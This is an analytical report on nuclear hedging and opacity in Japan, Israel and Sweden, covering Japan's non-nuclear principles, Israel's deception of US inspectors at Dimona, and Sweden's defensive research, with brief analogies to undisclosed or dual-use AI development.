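Japan's nuclear capability can have a strategic effect even if Japan never intended it as a hedge. A hedge works through what other governments believe a country could do, and they can believe it regardless of why the plants were built. Chinese military planners have to allow for the possibility of a Japanese bomb even if all of Japan's plutonium results from an optimistic fuel plan from the 1970s. American officials who want to keep Japan non-nuclear have a reason to keep their security guarantee convincing.

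Asking what Japan intends assumes that a single intention lies behind its nuclear capability, and there may never have been one. Engineers and energy officials can build a reprocessing plant to save on fuel imports, and decades later a prime minister who had nothing to do with it can mention its possible military use. Another minister at the same cabinet meeting may defend the plant only because jobs and contracts depend on it.

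"Hedge" describes how Japan's nuclear capability works better than it explains why the capability exists. Such a capability is only latent until someone in government maintains it, or draws attention to it, for the sake of the option to build weapons. Hedging can therefore begin long after the plants open, and it can stop when a cabinet changes. The remarks by Japanese leaders are reasonable evidence that some of them have used the capability as a hedge. Showing that Japan built or kept it for this purpose would take something like a record of ministers saving a plant on security grounds when the energy case had failed. Samuels and Schoff may be right that security considerations played a part, but Albessard is right that nobody has proved a coordinated plan.

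### The three non-nuclear principles

In December 1967, Sato publicly promised parliament that Japan would not possess or produce nuclear weapons, or allow anyone to bring them into the country. Parliament adopted these three non-nuclear principles as national policy in 1971, but they are still not law. According to Albessard, Sato did not want the principles to overshadow Japan's reliance on American nuclear weapons, and later governments of his Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) declined to legislate for the same reason. This explanation is more convincing than the view that leaving the principles out of law was another way of keeping the nuclear option open.

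The bans on possession and production apply to Japan's own weapons, most of which the NPT already prohibits. Governments have treated the ban on introduction, which concerns American weapons, much more loosely. Kishi and President Eisenhower secretly agreed in 1960 that U.S. ships could carry nuclear weapons through Japan without first consulting its government. Sato and President Nixon secretly agreed in 1969 that the United States could bring nuclear weapons back into the country in extreme circumstances. Kuramitsu explains that Washington has traditionally taken "introduction" to mean installing weapons on Japanese territory, so a port call does not count.

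In 2010 Foreign Minister Katsuya Okada made part of this flexibility public when he told a parliamentary committee that Japan's safety might, in an emergency, depend on a temporary visit by a nuclear-armed U.S. vessel. The government of the day, he said, would then have to stake its survival on the decision and explain it to the public. Okada belonged to the Democratic Party of Japan, which had traditionally been less supportive of the American alliance than the LDP, but LDP governments have since adopted his position.

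Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister in October 2025, has long wanted to go further. In a 2024 book she called the ban on introduction unrealistic for a country that expects American nuclear protection. Japan's 2022 National Security Strategy commits the country to observing the three principles, but her government is revising it, and in November 2025 she would not tell parliament whether they would stay in. At Nagasaki in August 2026 she said that the principles remained fundamental policy and that Japan would keep its NPT obligations (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Prime Minister Takaichi Spoke to the Press*). By October she saw "still room for discussion" about the wording, according to a Japanese newspaper report cited in Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026).

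In November the news agency Jiji Press reported, in *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026), that the government was leaning towards keeping the three principles but writing an exception along the lines of Okada's statement into the new documents. One likely motive is a new American nuclear-armed cruise missile, which the U.S. Navy plans to put on attack submarines by around 2034. The Navy may want those submarines to call at Japanese ports, and the old practice of not asking what is on board would be harder to maintain now that anyone can buy satellite images.

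None of this would bring Japan closer to building a bomb. The United States would own and control the weapons on a visiting submarine, and Japanese engineers would learn nothing from them about building a core. Even nuclear sharing, in which the United States would base weapons in Japan permanently and give it a say in their use, would not require Japan to make anything. Akira Kawasaki, a Japanese campaigner against nuclear weapons, points out in *非核三原則と原潜* (2026) that Takaichi has ruled out both Japanese weapons and nuclear sharing. In his view, the dispute is about whether Japan will allow port calls. Kuramitsu suggests that clearer rules for American weapons might even reduce Japan's interest in having its own, by making U.S. protection more believable.

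Hosting nuclear weapons is easy to confuse with building them, and some Japanese officials have added to the confusion. In December 2025 an adviser to Takaichi told reporters that Japan should possess nuclear weapons. Albessard treats such comments as a persistent minority view, and one adviser's opinion is not government policy. But suspicious neighbors remember such remarks when Japan changes the wording of its non-nuclear principles. The government is also considering whether to drop a reference to the principles from its rules on arms exports. Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026), which draws on the *Asahi Shimbun*, describes worries that this would encourage speculation that the government does not take the principles seriously.

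Chinese commentators have already responded, before the text is final. Sun (2026), in *Takaichi’s claim on nuclear policy wording*, an article for the state-run *Global Times*, quotes an expert who called Takaichi's October remarks an attempt to conceal Japan's "true intent". This is very weak evidence about a Japanese bomb, since the proposal concerns American ships and the Japanese press has discussed it for months. But it shows that when a state has a large latent capability, rivals can present almost any change in its nuclear policy as a step towards using that capability, and the state has no simple way to prove them wrong.

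Japanese voters are divided, though most polls show more support for keeping the existing policy. In August 2025, 69 percent of respondents to an *Asahi Shimbun* poll wanted to uphold the three principles. In a Nikkei poll, which Kuramitsu dates to December 2025, 46 percent favored keeping them and 39 percent favored a review. Takaichi won a large majority in February 2026, so she may think she can risk the argument. But at a December 1 meeting of her own party, the LDP, several participants urged caution about the exception, according to 中国新闻网's *日本推动修订“安保三文件”引批评* (2026), which relays Japanese reports.

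The government had promised the revised security documents by the end of 2026 but had not issued them by December 6. That day, the LDP's policy chief, Takayuki Kobayashi, said the exception was still among the options, according to Chinese state television's *视频丨日本在野党高层强调应坚持“无核三原则”* (2026). Politicians from the opposition Democratic Party for the People and Communist Party defended the principles on the same program. Between Takaichi taking office and the end of October 2026, local assemblies sent parliament's upper house nearly 300 written opinions asking it to respect the principles or turn them into law.

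## How has Israel kept its nuclear weapons unacknowledged?

Japan opens its plants to inspectors, who can account for its plutonium but can't verify what it intends to do. Israel also let inspectors into its main nuclear site for most of the 1960s, but it hid the plant that made the material for its bombs. By the time American officials accepted what had happened, Israel had the weapons, and the two governments settled on a policy of not discussing them.

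Most of the documentary evidence is American, because Israel keeps its nuclear archives closed. Two historians have published much of it: Avner Cohen, who helped develop the idea of opacity, and William Burr of the National Security Archive, a private research institute in Washington that collects declassified documents.

### A reactor in plain view

In 1957 France secretly agreed to help Israel build a nuclear complex near Dimona, in the Negev desert. *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025) describes the project as a secret within a secret. The reactor deal was hidden, and very few people on either side knew that the project also included a six-story underground plant for separating plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel, the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (2020), Israel ordered the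 plant from the French company Saint-Gobain in a separate deal. The company kept working on it after the French government ended its part in the project in 1960.

In September 1960 the American ambassador, Ogden Reid, was touring the Negev by helicopter when someone on board asked about a large building site. Addy Cohen, the Israeli finance official guiding the tour, said it was a textile plant. According to *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015), he later said he had made this up on the spot, because a relative of his wife had designed a real textile plant at Dimona. In December, after the story broke, he admitted to the Americans that "we have been misbehaving" and defended the project as a deterrent against Israel's Arab neighbors.

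The now-famous remark hid very little. JTA's *Construction Work on Israel's New Atomic Reactor is Kept No Secret* (1960) reported that month that anyone could see the site from the road south of Beersheba, and that busloads of workers left for it every morning. An American businessman had already told American diplomats in late July that Israel was building a power reactor. The diplomats could not determine the reactor's real purpose by looking at the site.

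Even so, the Americans did not find out until at least two years after the digging began. Cohen and Burr argue that if Washington had known a year or two earlier, it might have stopped the project by putting pressure on France and on Norway, which sold Israel heavy water for the reactor. That is speculation, but it explains why Israel worked so hard to deceive a friendly government.

### The correct report of December 1960

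On December 2, 1960, the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, a group of American intelligence specialists, reported that the Israeli project included a plutonium separation plant. This was the crucial fact, because a country can want a large reactor for many reasons, but if it also builds and hides a plant to extract the plutonium, weapons are by far the most likely purpose. Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, call it the only known American intelligence report to get this right without qualification.

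The finding disappeared from American estimates almost at once. On December 8 the CIA issued a broader estimate that allowed for several interpretations of the site, though it judged that making plutonium for weapons was "at least one major purpose". The next day, a report by the Atomic Energy Commission (1960), which ran the American nuclear program, also listed research and electricity among the possible uses. From 1961 until at least 1967, every known American estimate assumed that Israel had no large separation plant and would have to make a new decision to build one.

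Cohen and Burr call the disappearance a mystery, unless officials held the information so closely that only a few of them ever saw it. The report may also have been less persuasive because it did not explain how the committee knew about the plant. Within six months, detailed accounts began to arrive from scientists who had walked around the site, and a later analyst would have had only the report's unsupported claim to weigh against them.

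### The visits to Dimona

President Kennedy made a visit to Dimona a condition of normal relations with Israel, and two Atomic Energy Commission scientists toured the site on May 20, 1961. They left "satisfied that nothing was concealed from them", according to Cohen and Burr in *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem*. Their hosts had told them the reactor's power might later double, which would mean more plutonium. The visitors attributed this to cautious design.

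Ten days later Israel's prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, met Kennedy in New York and told him that the reactor's only purposes were peaceful "for the time being". Geronik (2018) quotes the historian Zaki Shalom, who thinks Ben-Gurion added the caveat in case the Americans later found out more and accused him of deceiving them. American intelligence analysts were less trusting than the scientists, but they could not tell whether Israel had a weapons program or a hedge. Later in 1961 they wrote that Israel had at least decided to be able to build weapons promptly if it chose to, and might already have decided on a weapons program.

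The second visit, in September 1962, lasted about 45 minutes. Two American scientists were returning from a trip to the Dead Sea when their Israeli hosts "spontaneously" offered them a tour. One of those hosts, Yuval Ne'eman, later said it was a trick to relieve the pressure for a formal inspection. Regular visits began in January 1964 and ended in 1969. The Jewish Virtual Library counts nine visits in all and Cohen and Burr count eight, apparently leaving out the 1962 tour. Their accounts make it possible to compare what Israel was doing with what the visitors concluded:

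| Visit | What Israel was doing | What the visitors concluded |
|---|---|---|
| May 1961 | Building the reactor | It was a peaceful research project, and Israel had concealed nothing |
| January 1964 | Finishing the main complex and building the underground plant | Israel intended research at present, and would need two or three years after a decision to make a bomb |
| January 1965 | Close to finishing the underground plant | A weapons program was not a near-term possibility |
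| 1966 | Starting to produce weapons-grade plutonium that year | They found no weapons work, but saw a "bare possibility" that the reactor had made about 3 kg of plutonium |
| April 1967 | Weeks from assembling its first devices | Dimona had no reprocessing plant, finished or under construction |

Israeli staff spent weeks preparing for each American visit. According to a 2024 Israeli documentary described in *60 years of denial about Israel’s nuclear weapons program* (CNN, in Egypt Independent, 2026), they walled off the elevator to the underground plant before the Americans arrived. The staff told the 1965 team that the spent fuel would probably go back to France, but Israel came to reprocess the reactor's fuel every six months.

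The terms of the visits helped Israel. According to the Stimson Center, Israel did not let the Americans bring instruments or take samples. In 1965, Prime Minister Levi Eshkol allowed them one day instead of the two they had asked for. The Americans also assumed that a separation plant would take about two years to build after a political decision, and they were fairly confident they would notice. But Israel had included the plant in its plans from the start, so annual visits were of little use, though they were a reasonable way to watch for a plant that did not exist yet.

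In February 1967, several Israeli sources told the American embassy that Dimona had a finished or nearly finished reprocessing plant and that Israel could have a bomb in six to eight weeks. The State Department's intelligence office doubted the timing but found some of the claims plausible, and it urged the next American team to visit Dimona to look into them. Nobody has established whether that team, which went in April, saw this advice. Its preliminary report ruled out a reprocessing plant.

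About a month later, in the crisis before the Six-Day War, Israel secretly assembled two or three nuclear devices at another site, using plutonium cores from Dimona. It planned to set one off as a demonstration if the country's existence was in danger. This account rests on the testimony of a key participant, which appeared in 2017, after his death.

### The 1969 understanding

Israel had promised not to be the first country to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In November 1968 Paul Warnke, a senior Pentagon official, asked the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, what "introduce" meant. Warnke thought that having the weapons was enough, but Rabin answered that a country had to test them and declare them publicly. According to *Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen and Burr, 2006), Warnke then realized that Israel already had the bomb. Rabin's definition was convenient but not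 absurd, since the NPT, which Israel was refusing to sign, also defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that has exploded a nuclear device.

Richard Nixon became president two months later, and his officials disagreed about what to do. Joseph Sisco of the State Department thought Israel might gather every component of a weapon and leave only final assembly and testing undone. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird wanted to stop the program. His deputy, David Packard, warned in a memorandum released by the National Security Archive that failing to press Israel "would involve us in a conspiracy" with it. The United States had leverage because it was about to deliver F-4 Phantom jets that Israel badly wanted. Sisco doubted that threats would work and expected a bitter political fight at home.

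In a July 1969 memorandum, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that the United States would ideally prevent Israel from having nuclear weapons, but might only need to keep Israel's possession from becoming "an established international fact". He feared that public knowledge of the program could lead the Soviet Union to increase its backing for Arab states, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nixon White House opposed Israeli nuclear efforts*. Withholding jets from Israel would also force the White House to explain why, which would reveal the program. Officials considered public disclosure "almost as dangerous as possession itself", according to documents quoted by Fox News.

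Nixon would not use the jets as leverage. On July 29, 1969, Packard and Elliot Richardson, the under secretary of state, asked Rabin whether Israel would sign the NPT, promise not to possess nuclear weapons, and hold off on deploying its Jericho missiles. Rabin did not answer. On September 26, Nixon met Prime Minister Golda Meir alone in the Oval Office. No record of their conversation has surfaced.

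Kissinger later wrote that Nixon had stressed to Meir that Israel should not visibly introduce nuclear weapons or start a test program. Cohen and Burr think Meir probably acknowledged, openly or tacitly, that Israel had a weapons capability. This informed guess fits what happened next. In October Rabin replied that Israel would not "become a nuclear power". Kissinger asked him how a country could become one without possessing nuclear weapons, and Rabin said only that his government preferred its own wording. Kissinger advised Nixon to accept the reply because it would give the administration a rationale on file for "standing down".

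In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that Israel did not intend to sign the NPT. The White House ended the visits to Dimona without telling the officials who arranged them. The National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) recounts that one of these officials was still trying to schedule a visit that June.

### Did Washington prefer not to know?

The Nixon White House plainly wanted to be fooled, but the earlier record is more mixed. Kennedy pushed harder on Dimona than any other president, and the 1966 inspectors recommended watching the whole country for a hidden plant. A government that wanted to be fooled would have done neither. Some Americans also guessed correctly. Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, told the U.S. embassy in January 1965 that he was nearly certain Israel had begun a weapons project, according to the National Security Archive's *Duplicity and Self-Deception*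 (2020). The embassy's science attaché, Robert Webber, was also sure of it.

But a clean report was useful in Washington. The first one allowed Kennedy's meeting with Ben-Gurion to go ahead, and President Johnson wanted to use later ones to reassure Egypt. A report that found evidence of a weapons program would have meant a confrontation with Israel and its American supporters. After the last visit, in July 1969, the inspectors complained that their own government would not support a real inspection in which they could ask "directly pertinent questions". American officials in the 1960s mostly wanted the truth about Dimona, but not enough to accept the political consequences of a proper search. Cohen and Burr leave open whether some of them sensed the truth and kept quiet.

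### How opacity works

Cohen, writing for the National Security Archive, describes *amimut* as a combination of secrecy, ambiguity and taboo. Israel's side of the bargain is not to test, declare or otherwise visibly display nuclear weapons. It kept to this even in the worst days of the 1973 war. When that war began, the head of Israel's atomic energy commission ordered his staff to stop communicating in writing.

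Israel also keeps the program secret at home. It has never published an official history of the program or allowed an insider to tell it. Because of military censorship, Israeli journalists usually attribute what they write about the arsenal to foreign sources. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Dimona, gave the London *Sunday Times* photographs of weapon components, and Israel imprisoned him for 18 years.

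The United States also keeps quiet about Israel's weapons. Cohen writes that, with one significant exception, it does not declassify material affirming that it knows Israel has them. The exception is a 1974 intelligence estimate that Israel had already produced nuclear weapons. In 1975 the State Department would not endorse the CIA's view even in a classified congressional hearing. American diplomats have also given Israel political cover at NPT review conferences. A small country that depends on foreign arms would find opacity much harder to maintain without such a patron.

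Israel's silence also spares its rivals some pressure to respond. An Egyptian president who only suspected that Israel had a bomb could leave the matter alone, but if Israel had announced it, his generals and newspapers would have demanded an Egyptian bomb. The State Department reasoned similarly in 1975, when it feared that a leaked American acknowledgment "would have the effect of fact".

This is the hardest benefit to verify. Egypt never built a bomb, but it had other reasons not to, and Iraq and Libya pursued nuclear weapons despite Israel's silence. Robert Gates, about to become defense secretary in 2006, listed Israel among the nuclear powers surrounding Iran when he explained why Iran might want a bomb. Opacity may have helped governments that wanted a reason to hold back, but it did not remove other governments' motive for seeking a bomb.

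The policy also works without fooling anyone. In 2006 Prime Minister Ehud Olmert named Israel in a list of nuclear-armed countries on German television. In July 2026 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu referred in a speech to a "textile factory" meeting with the head of the atomic energy commission. The policy survived because neither government treated such remarks as a declaration. Outsiders regularly publish estimates of the arsenal. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's nuclear arsenal in focus amid questions over Dimona construction* reports that the latest, from the Federation of American Scientists in November 2026, is about 90 warheads, the same as in 2021. The details remain secret, including the true size of the arsenal, the purpose of new construction at Dimona, and the circumstances in which Israel would use a nuclear weapon.

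### A hidden fact or an open question

Israel had nuclear devices by June 1967, and an inspector with unlimited access could have found them. The same inspector could not determine whether an undecided hedger will build a bomb, because the country's own leaders have not decided. A finished AI model that its developer has not disclosed would resemble the Israeli case, because the model already exists.

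From outside, a bluff can look like a real weapons program. In 1964 Johnson wanted to tell Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, that Dimona was peaceful, but Eshkol objected for months because he preferred to keep Nasser guessing. Robert Komer, a White House adviser, thought this reckless: "To appear to be going nuclear without really doing so is to invite trouble." He was criticizing Israel for bluffing, but Israel was finishing the plant that would supply its bombs. Others in Washington wondered whether American pressure had already derailed the program.

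Because the Americans mistook Israel's weapons program for a hedge, they believed they would have about two years' warning after an Israeli decision to build weapons. Most of the work they expected to fill those two years was already under way.

It is less clear when Israel itself stopped hedging. Francis Perrin, who ran France's atomic energy commission at the time, said the complex was a dedicated weapons project from the start. Cohen and Burr more cautiously describe Israel's original commitment in 1955 as a commitment to create an *option* to produce weapons. A plant for making bomb material is strong evidence of what its builders wanted, but it doesn't prove that the cabinet had already decided to assemble a bomb.

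### The cost to democracy

Cohen, the best-known historian of opacity, is also one of its critics. In 2006 he and Burr argued that the Nixon-Meir bargain had become an anachronism, damaging to the principles of a liberal democracy. Voters who cannot officially know that the weapons exist cannot properly debate how many their country needs, who may order their use, or whether an old reactor is safe. Cohen and Burr wanted Israel to tell the truth and normalize its nuclear affairs. They also thought the bargain exposed the United States to charges of a double standard and made it impossible to properly discuss a Middle East free of nuclear weapons.

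Opacity weakens democratic oversight in Israel, even if it has made the country safer. Britain and France also hide the details of their arsenals, but their parliaments can debate whether to have them. Israel's policy prevents official discussion of whether the weapons exist at all. A defender of opacity could reply that all nuclear powers keep secrets and that Israelis can read foreign estimates like anyone else. This answers only part of the criticism, because a newspaper estimate gives nobody the standing to question a minister. Deciding whether any gain in safety justifies the loss of oversight would require the public debate that opacity prevents.

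### The argument since the 2026 war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. In March, an Iranian missile struck the town of Dimona, near the nuclear center (Al-Monitor, 2026). On May 4, thirty Democratic members of Congress asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio what nuclear weapons Israel has and what would lead it to use them. *Democratic Lawmakers Challenge U.S. Policy on Israeli Nuclear Weapons* (Rostampour, 2026) calls this a rare congressional challenge to the policy.

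Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Joaquin Castro (2026), argues that Congress cannot judge the risk of escalation while the government refuses to discuss the weapons of a country fighting alongside U.S. forces. It also says that Washington cannot form a coherent policy on Iranian or Saudi nuclear ambitions while staying silent about Israel's arsenal. At a March hearing, the State Department's head of arms control had told Castro that he could not answer a question about the arsenal.

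The advocacy site Antiwar.com reports in *Rubio: ‘Most of the World Assesses’ That Israel Has Nuclear Weapons* that the State Department referred the lawmakers to the Israeli government. At a hearing in June, Rubio told Castro that "most of the world assesses" that Israel has the weapons, but defended official silence as a feature of American policy.

Matthew Kroenig, a nuclear strategist at Georgetown University, told CNN that an Israeli announcement could increase the pressure on other countries in the region to follow. Acknowledgment might also trigger American sanctions or a ban on arms sales, though the lawmakers offered to legislate around that problem, as Congress has done for India. Kroenig's point is harder to dismiss, because Saudi Arabia's crown prince has already said that his country would need a bomb if Iran built one, and a declared Israeli arsenal would give him another public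 argument. Still, governments in the region already plan on the assumption that Israel is nuclear-armed, so an announcement would mainly change what their leaders have to say in public.

Some critics want to end the ambiguity for Israel's own benefit. Beres (2026), in *How Israel’s Shift from ‘Deliberate Ambiguity’ to ‘Selective Disclosure’*, argues that Israel should disclose more, in stages, to strengthen deterrence. This would help only if Iran's leaders doubt that the weapons exist or would work, and there is little sign that they doubt either. They may well doubt that Israel would use the weapons in response to conventional missiles, but more openness would not necessarily make that threat believable. Hanson (2026), in *Israel wants to destroy Iran’s nuclear program*, instead argues that a nuclear-armed Israel cannot indefinitely justify wars to keep Iran from the bomb. She objects to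 the arsenal as much as to the silence, so acknowledgment alone would not resolve her objection.

The lawmakers' strongest point is about the war itself, and the administration could address it without either government making a public declaration. It could tell Congress in a classified briefing what it knows of Israel's red lines and what it would do if Israel crossed them. The State Department's refusal in 1975 suggests that officials would resist even that. But an ally at war has a much stronger claim to this information than the general public, and Congress has to decide whether to keep paying for the war.

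## How did Sweden keep a weapons option inside defensive research?

Unlike Israel, which built its bomb behind a reactor it described as peaceful, Sweden never built one. But for about ten years it funded research that brought a bomb closer, while its parliament officially refused to let scientists design one. The research was supposed to teach Sweden how to protect itself against a nuclear attack. Under a policy called "freedom of action", Sweden would put off the decision on nuclear weapons and try not to lose much time if it later decided to build them.

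Much of what historians know about the technical work comes from Thomas Jonter, who studied the declassified files of Sweden's defense research institute, FOA. Jonter wrote *Sweden and the Bomb* (2001) for the Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate, which wanted to show the IAEA that all such work had stopped. His account of how the work ended therefore calls for some caution, but his conclusions were his own, and several are awkward for the Swedish government.

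### The institute and the reactor company

FOA opened in April 1945. On August 17, eight days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the armed forces' representative on its council asked for an account of what anyone knew about the atomic bomb. The main purpose was protection, but FOA was interested from the beginning in whether Sweden could make a bomb. Its first report on the question, in 1948, was optimistic except about the cost.

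AB Atomenergi was founded in 1947 to develop civilian nuclear energy. The state owned four-sevenths of it, and 24 Swedish companies owned the rest. Atomenergi and FOA signed an agreement in 1949, and Jonter's *Nuclear weapons research in Sweden* describes how they divided the work. FOA studied the weapon and its effects, while Atomenergi worked on reactors and fuel and investigated how Sweden could produce weapons-grade plutonium.

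Atomenergi chose heavy-water reactors that run on natural uranium, which makes enrichment unnecessary. It had good civilian reasons to do so, since Sweden had large deposits of low-grade uranium and the United States was trying to keep nuclear materials and know-how out of Swedish hands, according to Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten's *Sverige, USA och kärnenergin*. But a reactor that used Swedish uranium, and heavy water bought without conditions, could also make plutonium for bombs, and no foreign supplier would have a right to inspect it.

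According to a 1955 FOA study, most of the money, plants and experience would still be useful to the civilian program if Sweden decided against nuclear weapons, and any plutonium could go back into reactors as fuel. Keeping the option would therefore cost little, as long as the civilian program still needed the same things as a military one.

### The two plans of July 1958

Only a small circle of politicians, officers and scientists discussed a Swedish bomb until 1954, when the head of the armed forces, Nils Swedlund, publicly recommended one. The Conservatives were in favor. The governing Social Democrats were split, and their women's federation, led by Inga Thorsson, became the strongest opponent. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) describes how Prime Minister Tage Erlander, who at first wanted the weapons, persuaded his party's board in 1956 to postpone the decision for two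 years. He argued that the scientists did not yet know enough, and that a Swedish decision could complicate disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union.

By July 1958 FOA had prepared two research plans, one for each answer parliament might give:

| | Device program | Protection program |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Provide the basis for designing a weapon | Learn how to defend against nuclear attack |
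| Staff | 395 | 283 |
| Estimated cost | About 120 million kronor | About 100 million kronor |
| Plutonium | 10 kg by 1965, and a prototype weapon in 1966 | Some, but not weapons-grade |

The protection program would have needed 72 percent as many staff and 83 percent as much money as the device program. These totals don't show how many people would have done the same work under either program, but a country that only wanted better shelters would hardly have needed so much.

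Still, the defensive purpose was real. Swedish commanders expected that any war with the Soviet Union might be nuclear, and they needed to know what weapons an attacker could use and what those weapons would do to tanks, fortifications and people. FOA studied how shock waves affect living organisms and how to clean up radioactive dust. It also had to understand how nuclear weapons work in order to predict what an enemy's weapons would be like.

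The government recommended the protection program, and parliament approved it that month. The bill ruled out research aimed directly at designing nuclear weapons unless parliament decided otherwise.

### What happened under the defensive label

The policy was contradictory. To make a serious decision in a few years, parliament would need to know how long a Swedish bomb would take to build and what it would cost, but a strict ban on design research would prevent anyone from finding out.

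A Social Democratic committee tried to resolve this in December 1959. It concluded that nobody could draw a clear line between protection research and weapon design, and that FOA should have wider limits. The government then refused FOA's request for 5.6 million kronor to prepare the basis for a weapon design, while widening the protection research. The new directive, issued in 1960, still forbade "research directed towards producing basic technical and economic information" for making or testing nuclear weapons.

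Yet in the spring and summer of 1960, Atomenergi delivered several studies that FOA had ordered on how to produce weapons-grade plutonium. They included staffing needs and precise cost estimates for a Swedish plutonium factory. In February 1962, another group, which worked closely with FOA, reported to the head of the armed forces on what it would take to acquire 100 tactical nuclear weapons. It put the cost at between 1.1 and 2 billion kronor, or about 5 percent of the defense budget from 1965 to 1975. The group proposed making every preparation first and postponing the final decision until Sweden could add the weapons fairly quickly.

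From the 1962/63 budget year, the ban no longer appeared in FOA's directives. The reason is unknown. Jonter thinks the government needed the technical work but didn't dare ask parliament to permit more of it, because opposition to the bomb was growing.

### How close did Sweden get?

Jonter argues that Sweden had a latent capability by 1955, two years earlier than the political scientist Stephen Meyer had estimated. He uses Meyer's definition, the ability to *start* a program that would produce at least one weapon a year. This is a low bar, since the 1955 study expected production to take eight to ten years, or perhaps six to eight if Sweden hurried.

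Official estimates over the next decade show surprisingly little progress. In 1958 FOA estimated that a prototype would take about seven years from a decision in mid-1959. The 1962 report gave 1972 as the date for the first weapon, because the civilian reactors needed to build it were late. In 1965 the military estimated five and a half years from a decision to production. The early figures were probably too optimistic, so Sweden had learned more than this comparison suggests, but after ten years of research it was still years away from a bomb.

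It is hard to accept Jonter's judgment that Sweden in the mid-1960s could probably have produced its first weapon within two years. Sweden had no reprocessing plant, and a 1961 study estimated that building one would take four years. It was also short of heavy water that it could use without foreign inspection. FOA only ever handled about 0.7 kg of plutonium, less than a tenth of a significant quantity, and borrowed some of that from abroad. *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (Jonter, 2010) describes a program capable of producing weapons "within a few years", which fits the evidence better.

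Stockholm University's summary of Thomas Jonter's 2016 book, *The Key to Nuclear Restraint*, describes Sweden as very close to putting a bomb together. That is a fair description of what Swedish scientists knew, but it is misleading about what Sweden could have produced.

### A cover or a compromise?

The dispute over whether the research was defensive began in 1985, when the journalist Christer Larsson published a series in the magazine *Ny Teknik*. He accused a small group of ministers, officers and scientists of running a bomb program that they hid from parliament and even from part of the government. He wrote that by 1965 Sweden was six months from its first weapon.

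The government asked Olof Forssberg, the chief legal official at the defense ministry, to investigate. In 1987 he rejected Larsson's account on almost every point. In his view, FOA had obeyed its instructions, the government had known what it was doing, and parliament had accepted that the research would include some design work. But he confirmed that, up to 1968, an important secondary motive for the research was to preserve Sweden's freedom to make its own nuclear weapons.

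Jonter takes a position between them. He agrees with Forssberg that parliament never banned all preparations, and that its defense committee could have asked to see the secret files. But he concludes that FOA exceeded its limits a few times between 1958 and 1962, most clearly with the plutonium studies. He considers two possible defenses, that FOA ordered the studies on behalf of the head of the armed forces, who was not bound by the directive, or that the directive banned only research, not the collection of information. Neither defense helps the government much, because a limit that officials could avoid so easily would have restricted almost nothing. Anders Fröman, a former FOA scientist who helped Jonter get the files declassified, did not accept his analysis of the protection research.

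Jonter's wording became blunter. In 2001 he wrote of a political game, and in his 2019 article he wrote that protection research was, for practical purposes, "a cover" for technical preparations.

The "protection" label was probably both a cover and a compromise. Erlander needed to hold his party together, and the label let opponents of the bomb vote for the same budget as its supporters. It also made it harder for voters, and for members of parliament who did not ask, to see that officials were pricing a plutonium factory. Larsson's claim that ministers were deceived is much weaker, because the defense minister, Sven Andersson, was closely involved in defense planning and almost certainly knew about the studies.

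As in Japan, people wanted different things from the same program. Swedlund wanted nuclear weapons, Thorsson wanted to prevent them, and Erlander had not made up his mind. But Sweden's official policy was to remain undecided, which makes it a much clearer case of undecided hedging than Japan.

### Where defense and design overlap

In January 1963 an FOA chemist, Jan Rydberg, recorded a conversation with Glenn Seaborg, the head of the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission. Seaborg asked whether Sweden was planning to produce nuclear weapons. Rydberg replied, accurately, that Sweden had no such program, but that its protection research generated knowledge that would be useful if it ever decided to have one.

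Anyone who understands a weapon well enough to defend against it knows some of what is needed to build it. An inspector could have established that FOA's scientists sincerely wanted to protect Swedes from fallout and still learned almost nothing about whether Sweden was keeping the option of a bomb. The same difficulty arises when developers study dangerous AI capabilities for defense.

Defensive and weapons research do not overlap completely, however. Civil defense planners do not need to know what a Swedish plutonium factory would cost or how many people it would employ. Jonter also considers the cost calculations the hardest part of the work to defend as protection research. An outsider looking for a hedge would therefore learn more by looking for results that only a builder could use than by asking what the research was for. But such results can fit into a few secret reports, which are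 far easier to hide than a reactor.

A defensive label could also justify only acquiring knowledge, not building a reprocessing plant or storing tonnes of heavy water. Sweden depended on its civilian nuclear program for those.

### Why the option lapsed

The civilian program stopped being useful to the military in the early 1960s. The United States had begun selling enriched uranium at prices Swedish natural uranium could not match, but buyers had to promise not to use the American uranium for weapons and to accept American inspection. Sweden's planned reactor at Marviken, which the 1962 group had chosen as the best source of plutonium, was now likely to run on American fuel. Atomenergi also had no urgent civilian need for its own reprocessing plant, since a shared European one was under construction in Belgium.

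Swedish scientists suspected that the Americans had cut the price to stop them. Seaborg denied it to Rydberg. Jonter left the question open in 2001, but by 2019 he treated the price cut as a deliberate measure against proliferation. The United States had a firm policy against a Swedish bomb by 1960, and it had additional leverage because Sweden wanted American missile technology.

The United States may also have made a Swedish bomb seem less necessary. *Sweden and the erosion of the nuclear taboo* (2026), from the Polish research institute OSW, states that Sweden secretly received American security assurances in the 1960s, including nuclear ones. Jonter notes that a 1960 American policy document envisaged helping Sweden against a Soviet attack, but he finds no evidence that anyone told the Swedish government. Swedish commanders still seem to have expected American protection, and that expectation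 alone would have weakened their case for a bomb.

The armed services had other reasons to lose interest in the bomb. The army and navy feared that the air force would get most of the nuclear money, and the air force feared that nuclear weapons would take money from its new fighter. In 1965 the head of the armed forces called the bomb a political matter and asked only for funds to continue research.

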